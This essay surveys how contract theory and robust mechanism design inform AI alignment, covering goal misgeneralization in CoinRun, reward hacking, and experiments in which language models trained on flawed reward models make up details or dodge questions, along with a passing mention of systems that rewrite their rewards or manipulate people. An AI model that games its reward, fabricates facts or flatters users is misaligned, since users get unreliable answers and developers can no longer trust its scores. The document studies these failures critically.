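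The guarantee also assumes that the principal cares only about output. Suppose an unknown action costs the agent nothing and yields 200, but does 1,000 of damage that the contract doesn't measure. If the contract gives the agent half the output, the agent takes the action and earns 100. The principal keeps the other 100, well above her guarantee of 25, but the damage leaves her 900 worse off overall.

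The proof's second step assumes that the agent gets nothing from an action except his pay. If an unknown action might also give him a private benefit of up to 24, the best share rises to 70% and her guarantee falls from 25 to 9. If the benefit might be 75 or more, no contract guarantees her anything. Carroll therefore calls the model unsuitable for cases where the agent could gain a lot from undesirable actions, such as stealing the entire output. This is a serious limitation for AI systems, because nobody knows how to limit how much an AI system could gain from acting on an unintended preference.

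If the agent could pay the principal up front, she could sell him the whole output for 75 and be safe from anything he did to it, but she would still bear the damage outside the contract.

Carroll's result addresses part of the worry about unforeseen actions. It protects the principal against an agent who finds an easier way to earn his pay and produces much less than she hoped. It does not protect her against an agent who finds a harmful way to produce more, and giving him a share of the output can encourage this. The result also assumes that the agent compares payoffs, which a trained policy may not do.

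### Just outside the assumed set

The worst case depends on which cases the designer considers. Ball and Kattwinkel (2024), in *Robust Robustness*, illustrate this with a seller who knows only the median of what buyers would pay. If the median is 10 and she charges 10, at least half of buyers will buy, so she earns at least 5 per buyer on average, and no other design guarantees as much. But if the median is really 9.99, every buyer may value the item at 9.99, in which case she would sell nothing.

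Ball and Kattwinkel call a guarantee robust only if it still approximately holds just outside the assumed set. They find that many well-known worst-case designs fail this test. The designs are often simple because the worst case they guard against is odd, such as one where half of all buyers value the item at exactly 10. A small change in those values can greatly affect how well the design performs.

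Moving the edge of the set doesn't help by itself. If the seller allows for any median down to 9.50 and charges 9.50, she might still sell nothing if the median is 9.49. Ball and Kattwinkel propose adding every distribution within some distance of the original set, where the distance depends on both how many buyers' values differ and by how much.

Suppose she allows buyers' values to shift by 0.1 on average from a distribution with a median of 10. A price of 10 guarantees her no revenue, because a tiny shift can put every buyer's value below it. At a price of 9, at most a tenth of buyers can drop from 10 to just under 9, so at least 40% still buy and she earns at least 3.60. If the average shift is 0.11 instead, she still earns at least 3.51.

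The worst-case criterion can also rank two designs as equal when one never does worse and sometimes does better. Suppose every customer would pay 4 for a basic product, and some would pay 9 for a deluxe one. A shop that sells only the basic product for 4 has the same worst case as a shop that also offers the deluxe version for 8, even though the second shop can earn more. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, proposes breaking such ties by comparing the next-worst case, continuing to the one after that if the designs are still tied.

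Machine learning has similar problems. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) lists three reasons why a model may meet data unlike its training data, only the last of which involves someone trying to find the worst case: the training data never represented the world well, the world has changed, or an attacker has altered the inputs.

A spam filter might score a message by adding one measurement and subtracting twice another, then block the message if the score is positive. If a spam message scores 0.5 and the spammer can change each measurement by at most 0.1, the score can fall by at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the filter is certain to block it. If the spammer can change each measurement by 0.2, the score can fall by 0.6 and the message can get through. The guarantee that the filter will block this message therefore holds only if the spammer's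 changes are small enough.

Auctions learned by neural networks can have the same weakness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes a common training method that penalizes the auction for the most any bidder could gain by lying. A program searches for the most profitable lie, and if the search is weak, the auction seems incentive compatible until somebody searches harder. The auction can also fail when bidders' values differ from those in training. The seller in Ball and Kattwinkel's example at least knows which distributions her guarantee covers, whereas a search that finds no profitable lie doesn't show which lies are harmless.

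Designers can sometimes build incentive compatibility into the network's structure instead, though this restricts the auctions the network can learn. In *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, the economists Brooks and Du (2025) call a mechanism "portable" if it keeps performing well in environments other than the one it was optimized for. Machine learning researchers would say that such a mechanism generalizes out of distribution.

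### Robust abilities and robust goals

An AI system can fail in a new situation by acting incompetently or by competently doing the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the second kind of failure in CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the trained agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

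In another game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward had not specified whether color or shape mattered.

An earlier public version of the paper called this an "objective robustness failure". Langosco and colleagues give two reasons for changing the name to "goal misgeneralization", a term Rohin Shah proposed. One was to avoid confusion with reward misspecification (a possible jingle, in the psychologists' terms). In reward misspecification, the designer rewards the wrong thing, and the system scores well while doing something unintended, like the boat that circled around its targets. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, scores badly on a reward that was correct all along. The other reason was to avoid having two names for one phenomenon (a jangle).

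The new name also drops the word "robustness", although *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) still classifies the problem as a kind of robustness failure. The paper cautions that many of its examples were built to show the problem, so they provide little evidence of how common it is.

Alignment researchers use "robust" to describe abilities. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* defines an agent as "capability robust" if it performs well on its behavioral objective, the goal it appears to pursue, even outside its training conditions. A commenter objected that no agent can do well under every possible change, so the definition is unclear until it specifies which changes count. An economist would have to specify those changes before proving that a mechanism is robust.

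Capability robustness also isn't always desirable. If the CoinRun agent had got stuck whenever the coin moved, it would have failed harmlessly. Langosco and colleagues warn that an agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. A report that a system has become more robust may therefore describe an improvement or a new danger.

Varied training helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went after it far more often in the test.

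Worst-case design is more systematic, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies it to this problem. A policy's *regret* on a level is the best possible reward minus the reward it gets. Suppose the coin is away from the end in 2% of levels, and a policy that always runs right misses it there. That policy averages 9.80, while one that goes to the coin averages 10. Training that gets within 0.30 of the best average could produce either policy. But running right has a regret of 10 on its worst level, so training that gets within 0.30 of the lowest possible worst-case regret would rule it out.

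*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves a general version of this contrast. In its experiments on simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods kept the intended goal more reliably than standard training, although they didn't always find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret. The approach uses the economists' imagined opponent, who here picks the level, but not Carroll's contract or any other form of pay. It depends on which levels the opponent can choose from. If the coin is at the right-hand end in all of them, running right has no regret, and the two policies score the same.

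## What contract theory says about reward hacking

The boat that collected points without finishing the race is an example of *reward hacking*, because it scored well on a reward that left something out. Employers had this problem long before AI developers did, and economists have a standard model of it. Alignment researchers have borrowed from this work since 2018, so we can follow one borrowed idea from the original theorem to experiments on language models.

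### Paying teachers for test scores

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to drill whatever the tests cover and neglect creative thinking and writing. In the usual contract models, the agent has one task, and a bonus can only change how hard the agent works. When there are several tasks, a bonus also affects how the agent divides attention among them.

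Suppose a teacher will work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how she divides them. The school values the hours she spends on basic skills multiplied by the hours she spends on creative thinking, because neither is much use without the other. On a fixed wage she splits her time as the school asks, which is worth 20 × 20 = 400. If the school adds a bonus for test scores, she works 44 hours, all on basic skills, and the result is worth 44 × 0 = 0. The fixed wage is better even though the tests measure basic skills perfectly. (This requires a teacher who will do some work without a bonus, which Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume.)

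The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonus should be on any task that competes with it for the agent's time. Employers can also redesign the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give one the easily measured tasks and a steep bonus, and give the other the remaining tasks. These results don't depend on the agent disliking risk, so they could also apply to a trained model.

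### Incomplete contracts and misspecified rewards

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield brought this result into alignment as part of a broader comparison. Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons for such gaps with reasons why reward functions are wrong:

| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions have gaps |
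| --- | --- |
| Nobody can foresee every situation | Designers can't either, so systems cause side effects |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | So are engineering and design |
| Courts can't verify some terms | Nobody knows how to train a system on some goals |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward |
| The parties leave gaps for a court to fill | Designers leave gaps for a third party to fill |
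| One side hides what it knows | Designers withhold information, or a system protects its current reward |

The last row is the least natural match because an AI system, unlike a worker, doesn't start with its own interests and bargain over its reward. But it can still make people worse off by doing well on a reward that differs from what they want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such a system *weakly strategic*. The boat is an example, and it didn't need to understand anything about its designers. A *strongly strategic* system would rewrite its reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate people.

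*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) likewise argues that an artificial agent has no inherent values and that conflict comes from specifying its objective incompletely. This is true of the reward function but less true of the trained policy, which may pursue something nobody wrote down, as the CoinRun agent did.

For weakly strategic systems, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude, like opponents of test-based pay, that it may be better to reward a measurable goal less than one could, or not at all. A self-driving car that gets a strong, precise reward for speed may ignore a weak, unreliable one for letting other drivers merge.

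"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" explains why gaps in a contract matter less for people than gaps in a reward function do for robots. A worker paid by the box to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in her path, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Law and custom add these terms to her contract, but nothing adds them to a robot's reward function. The theory of incomplete contracts takes much of this background for granted, so its results may understate the harm that the same gap would cause in a reward function.

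### A proxy that leaves things out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned the comparison into a mathematical model. In the model, people care about several features of the world, but the system's objective includes only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs among the features.

One of the paper's examples is a website that recommends content and has four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community wellbeing. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the features start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the system's objective includes only the first two. As the system shifts resources evenly from the last two to the first two, the total rises to 20, when all four features equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, lower than at the start, when diversity and wellbeing reach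 zero and the first two features reach 7.07 each.

In this example the damage stops at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any fixed incomplete objective eventually makes people arbitrarily badly off if a feature it omits can fall far enough. The theorem also assumes that moving the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

People can avoid this by revising the objective. If the website's owners stopped the system at 5, 5, 5 and 5, they would keep the whole gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates guarantee improvement if the objective always covers the features people currently care about most, the system doesn't waste resources, and it changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the objective.

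### Effort moves to what the reward model scores

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI systems directly. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of an answer has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. Effort is limited.
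5. Each new tool an agent can use adds dimensions of quality, and so do many pairs of tools.

The main theorem uses the first four, plus an assumption about behaviour. Each quality i has a true weight wᵢ, which is how much it matters to the principal, and if the evaluation covers it, a reward weight rᵢ. The agent acts as if it were maximising total quality with these weights:

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a scored quality
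- (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unscored quality

The number λ measures how much the score drives the agent's behaviour. At 0, the agent cares about exactly what the principal cares about, and at 1, it cares only about the score.

Suppose politeness and correctness matter equally in a chatbot's answers, each with a true weight of 1. Each quality equals the square root of the effort the chatbot spends on it, and total effort is 1. The reward model scores only politeness, with a weight of 1.5. If λ is 0.6, the chatbot acts as if the reward model's score had a weight of 0.6 and the true value a weight of 0.4. Politeness then has a combined weight of 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.3, and correctness has a weight of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

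With square roots, the best split for the chatbot is in proportion to the squares of these weights, 1.69 to 0.16, so it spends about 91% of its effort on politeness and 9% on correctness. Total quality is √0.91 + √0.09, or about 1.25, compared with 1.41 for an even split.

In the proof of the theorem, the ratio of the agent's weight to the true weight is 1 − λ for every unscored quality and higher for every scored one. At its optimum, the agent must value a little extra effort equally on every quality, or it would move effort from one to another. Suppose correctness got at least as much effort as in the ideal split. Politeness has gained weight relative to correctness, so it would have to get more effort than in the ideal split. The two together would then exceed the available effort, so correctness must get less than in the ideal split.

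Wang and Huang call the ratio of the agent's weight to the true weight the *distortion index*. Here it is 1.3 for politeness and 0.4 for correctness. They suggest that developers compute it before releasing a model, to see which qualities will get too much or too little effort. For example, if evaluators struggle to tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing but wrong one, the reward model will give pleasing answers too much weight. Developers could then predict from the index that the model will flatter users.

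The split of effort depends only on the ratio between the agent's weights. Halving all the weights would leave the split unchanged. Wang and Huang's rule that a scored quality gets too little effort if its index is below 1 is therefore wrong. If the reward weight on politeness falls from 1.5 to 0.5, the agent's weights are 0.7 and 0.4. Politeness then has an index of 0.7 but still gets about 75% of the effort. A developer who followed the rule would try to make the chatbot more polite when it already spends too much effort on politeness.

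### Whether reward hacking is inevitable

Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural result of any limited evaluation and not a bug that developers can fix. This conclusion relies on λ being above zero, which they assume. If λ is zero, the chatbot splits its effort evenly, however little the reward model scores. It is plausible that training always leaves some gap, but the theorem doesn't show this. The size of the gap also matters:

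| λ | Effort on politeness | Total quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 1.414 |
| 0.1 | 58% | 1.410 |
| 0.3 | 73% | 1.374 |
| 0.6 | 91% | 1.250 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.000 |

At 0.1, reward hacking is still "inevitable", but it costs the principal only 0.3% of total quality.

The loss also shrinks towards zero as the reward weight does. This resembles the fixed wage for teachers, but here the reason is that the chatbot's total effort is fixed and it already values both qualities equally, so the reward can do nothing useful. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus also makes the agent work harder, and the employer has to weigh that gain against the distortion. Wang and Huang's model leaves out that gain, so it shows that a reward distorts effort, but a developer can't use it to decide how much reward to give.

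The second axiom is also weaker than the assumption the theorem needs. The axiom requires only that a grader report fewer numbers than there are qualities, while the theorem requires a score that doesn't depend on some quality at all. A grader who gives one overall mark, the sum of politeness and correctness, satisfies the axiom but not the theorem's assumption. An agent that maximises this mark would still split its effort evenly. Wang and Huang object that a single score pushes the agent in only one direction, but that direction can be the right one. Many scores do leave out some quality completely, but one has to check this for each grader.

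Wang and Huang's claim that more tools make hacking worse without limit fails in the model itself. Suppose every tool and every pair of tools adds one quality, all equally important, and the evaluation covers three qualities per tool, with the same weights as before. With 10 tools it covers 30 of 55 qualities, and with 1,000 tools it covers 3,000 of 500,500. The share covered falls towards zero, as they say, but the loss compared with the best split of effort also falls, from about 11% to about 1.4%, because the few scored qualities can't draw much effort away from so many others. More tools could still make hacking worse if developers put ever larger rewards on the qualities they do score.

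Finally, a trained policy may not act as if it were maximising anything like this. Wang and Huang suggest testing whether it does, using conditions like Afriat's for a shopper's purchases. If an agent passed, its choices would fit some utility function, but not necessarily one with these weights. And since a reward only strengthens behaviour that occurs, a chatbot that never flatters anyone in training won't learn to flatter, whatever its distortion index.

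Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a separate argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They accept that a designer can fix any particular failure once someone has found it, but argue that a highly capable agent has too many possible failures for anyone to rule out in advance. They prove a lower limit on how much information a safe objective must contain. This limit grows when few outcomes are acceptable, and when the agent can rarely bring about any particular outcome.

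The amount of information required depends on the values put into the formula. Suppose acceptable performance is 0.5, an agent with an arbitrary objective would achieve about 0.01, and an agent can bring about any given outcome in one environment out of a million. The formula then gives a minimum of 2.3 million bits, or only about 0.3 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that specifying a single safe outcome might take terabytes. Their first theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. A later version allows for groups of outcomes with the same value.

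They also prove that, under a mild condition, some limited amount of optimisation does better than none, even when full optimisation would be catastrophic. This result is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for weak bonuses, though it comes from a different model.

### Two reward models that couldn't check facts

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing these ideas in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained small language models (one to two billion parameters) against two equally accurate reward models, one based on Qwen and the other on Llama. They used two larger reward models as a stand-in for true quality.

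As training went on, the scores kept rising, but quality levelled off. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in score had no matching gain in quality. Wang, Du and colleagues call this part of the gain "rent", a term borrowed from the economics of firms that seek favours from a regulator. It differs from the contractor's agency rent in the lake example because the model doesn't keep anything.

Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen one instead rewarded confident detail. In 97% to 100% of tests, models trained on it invented details about studies, laws and companies that don't exist. The Llama one rewarded the appearance of diligence, so models trained on it often explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. They left 67% or 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, depending on the model. One model's share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%.

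This fits Wang and Huang's prediction that effort shifts towards what the reward model rewards and away from a quality it doesn't score. It also shows why the direction of the distortion matters. Neither reward model lowered a chatbot's score for repeating a user's mistake, but neither raised its score for doing so, and this kind of sycophancy didn't increase.

The experiment doesn't show the eventual collapse that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell predict for a fixed objective. Wang, Du and colleagues think the usual penalty for diverging from the original model prevented it. Quality fell slightly after its peak in a run with a weaker penalty, and hardly at all in runs with stronger ones.

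### What AI changes in the economics

Unlike an employer who doubles a bonus, a developer who doubles a training reward doesn't have to pay for it, compensate the model for risk, or stop it from quitting. The usual limits on strong incentives are therefore absent, but such incentives can still distort effort.

This also matters for a result about teams that *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) applies to language models. Bengt Holmstrom showed in 1982 that if members of a team must share exactly what they produce, and nobody can see individual effort, no way of sharing it will generally get everyone to work efficiently. Suppose extra effort by one of four members costs her 30 and adds 100 to the output. Her equal share of the gain is 25, so she doesn't make the effort. Giving each member the full 100 would solve this, but it would take 400, and the effort only produced 100.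 Training rewards don't have to come out of the output, so a developer training four copies of a model can give each copy the full 100, and Holmstrom's theorem doesn't apply. The developer still has the separate problem that a shared reward carries little information about which copy earned it.

Large rewards and penalties can also make training noisier. Wang, Du and colleagues checked a random share of answers during training, replaced their scores with true quality, and penalized the model when the original score was much too high. They kept the average penalty the same whatever the check rate, which should deter equally well in Gary Becker's model of crime. With checks on 20% of answers, judges preferred the trained model to the original 71% of the time. With checks on 2% and penalties ten times as large, they preferred it 67% of the time, about the same as with no checks. The researchers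 partly attributed this to noise, since a few heavily penalized answers dominated each update.

Developers can also inspect a reward model much more easily than an employer can inspect a manager's thinking. Wang and Huang want to read the reward weights from the model's internal gradients. But developers can't adjust "correctness" as an input, so in practice they have to compare answers that differ in a single respect. Wang, Du and colleagues removed one habit at a time, such as bullet points or disclaimers, from answers and scored them again. Together, these habits explained only 6% to 30% of the unearned gain, or up to half when length was included.

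Inspecting a reward model can still give useful warnings. The Qwen reward model already scored invented details above honest uncertainty before reinforcement learning began, so a developer who had checked this could have predicted the fabrication.

Copying a model makes it easier to follow Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to divide tasks between jobs. A school that wants to separate test preparation from creative thinking needs two teachers, while a developer can train two copies of a model on different rewards. This only helps if the tasks are separable. One copy can't make an answer polite while another independently makes it correct. Copies also allow better experiments, because researchers can train the same starting model under several reward schemes, whereas economists can't restart the same worker in the same job under different pay schemes.

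### Designing the reward as a contract

RLHF developers usually train on a reward model's scores unchanged. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ask whether different scores would serve users better. They model this as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The reward model's provider moves first, like a principal offering a contract. The language model responds by multiplying its original probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1, where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original probabilities.

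In one example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and β is 1. If the provider uses these values as rewards, the odds of a neutral answer rise by a factor of 2.7, but its probability only reaches 23%, and the user gets an average value of 1.23. With rewards of 0 for the slanted answer and 3 for the neutral one, the neutral answer appears 69% of the time and the user's average rises to 1.69.

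Larger rewards would help even more in this example, but they also push the model further from its original behaviour and make reward hacking more likely. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore cap the reward. They prove that the best scheme gives the full reward to every answer above some threshold and nothing to those below it. The threshold equals the average value the user ends up with.

Which answers the provider should reward depends on how often the model already gives each one. Suppose answers are worth 1, 2 or 3, the cap is 2 and β is still 1. If the model originally gives them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the provider should reward only the best answer, and the average value is 2.43. If the shares are 60%, 38% and 2%, the best answer is too rare to rely on, so the provider should also reward the answer worth 2, and the average value is 1.87.

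Wang, Lin and colleagues tested a smoothed version of this rule on two models with eight billion parameters, using it to steer word choice during writing without retraining the models. It achieved the highest average reward in every setting they report. In one, a Llama model scored 1.62 without steering, 2.97 with ordinary steering, and 3.29 with the shaped reward. GPT-4 judged answers produced with the shaped reward at least as good as those from ordinary steering 67% of the time. That figure includes ties, so even a method that made no difference would score above half.

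The method is set up as a contract problem, but it assumes that the original scores measure what the user values, which leaves out the difficulty Holmstrom and Milgrom studied. They advise weakening incentives when the scores miss something, and in that case exaggerating the rewards can do harm. Suppose the neutral answers contain an error that the reward model doesn't detect, so they are actually worth 0.5 to the user. The user then gets an average value of 0.88 with ordinary rewards, but only 0.65 with the shaped ones. Before deciding whether to weaken incentives or exaggerate rewards, a developer has to find out whether the problem is a biased model or an incomplete score.

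### Whether the transfer came late

Alignment researchers were using Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 result by 2018 at the latest. The survey of AI accidents that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss, which includes reward hacking, dates from 2016, so researchers drew the analogy about as soon as they had a research problem to apply it to.

The calculations came later. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had modeled incomplete objectives by 2021, and Phelps and Ranson ran their shopping experiment in 2023. Much of the remaining work dates from 2026. That year, Wang and Huang adapted the multitask model itself, and Agarwal and colleagues, who also cite the 2018 paper, trained a solver and an auditor. Researchers began using peer prediction, which also comes from economics, to train language models at about the same time.

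The theory shows little sign of having changed how companies train their models. The penalty for straying from the original model works like a weak bonus, but Wang, Lin and colleagues explain that developers introduced it to keep the model fluent. They tested their own method only on steering a finished model and left training to future work. Wang, Du and colleagues also examined three series of publicly released models, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. In each, formatting such as lists became 15 to 24 percentage points more common during training on preferences, then stayed level when developers switched to rewards that a program can check. Some of that formatting may help readers, but it also accounted for more unearned reward than any other habit under the Qwen reward model.
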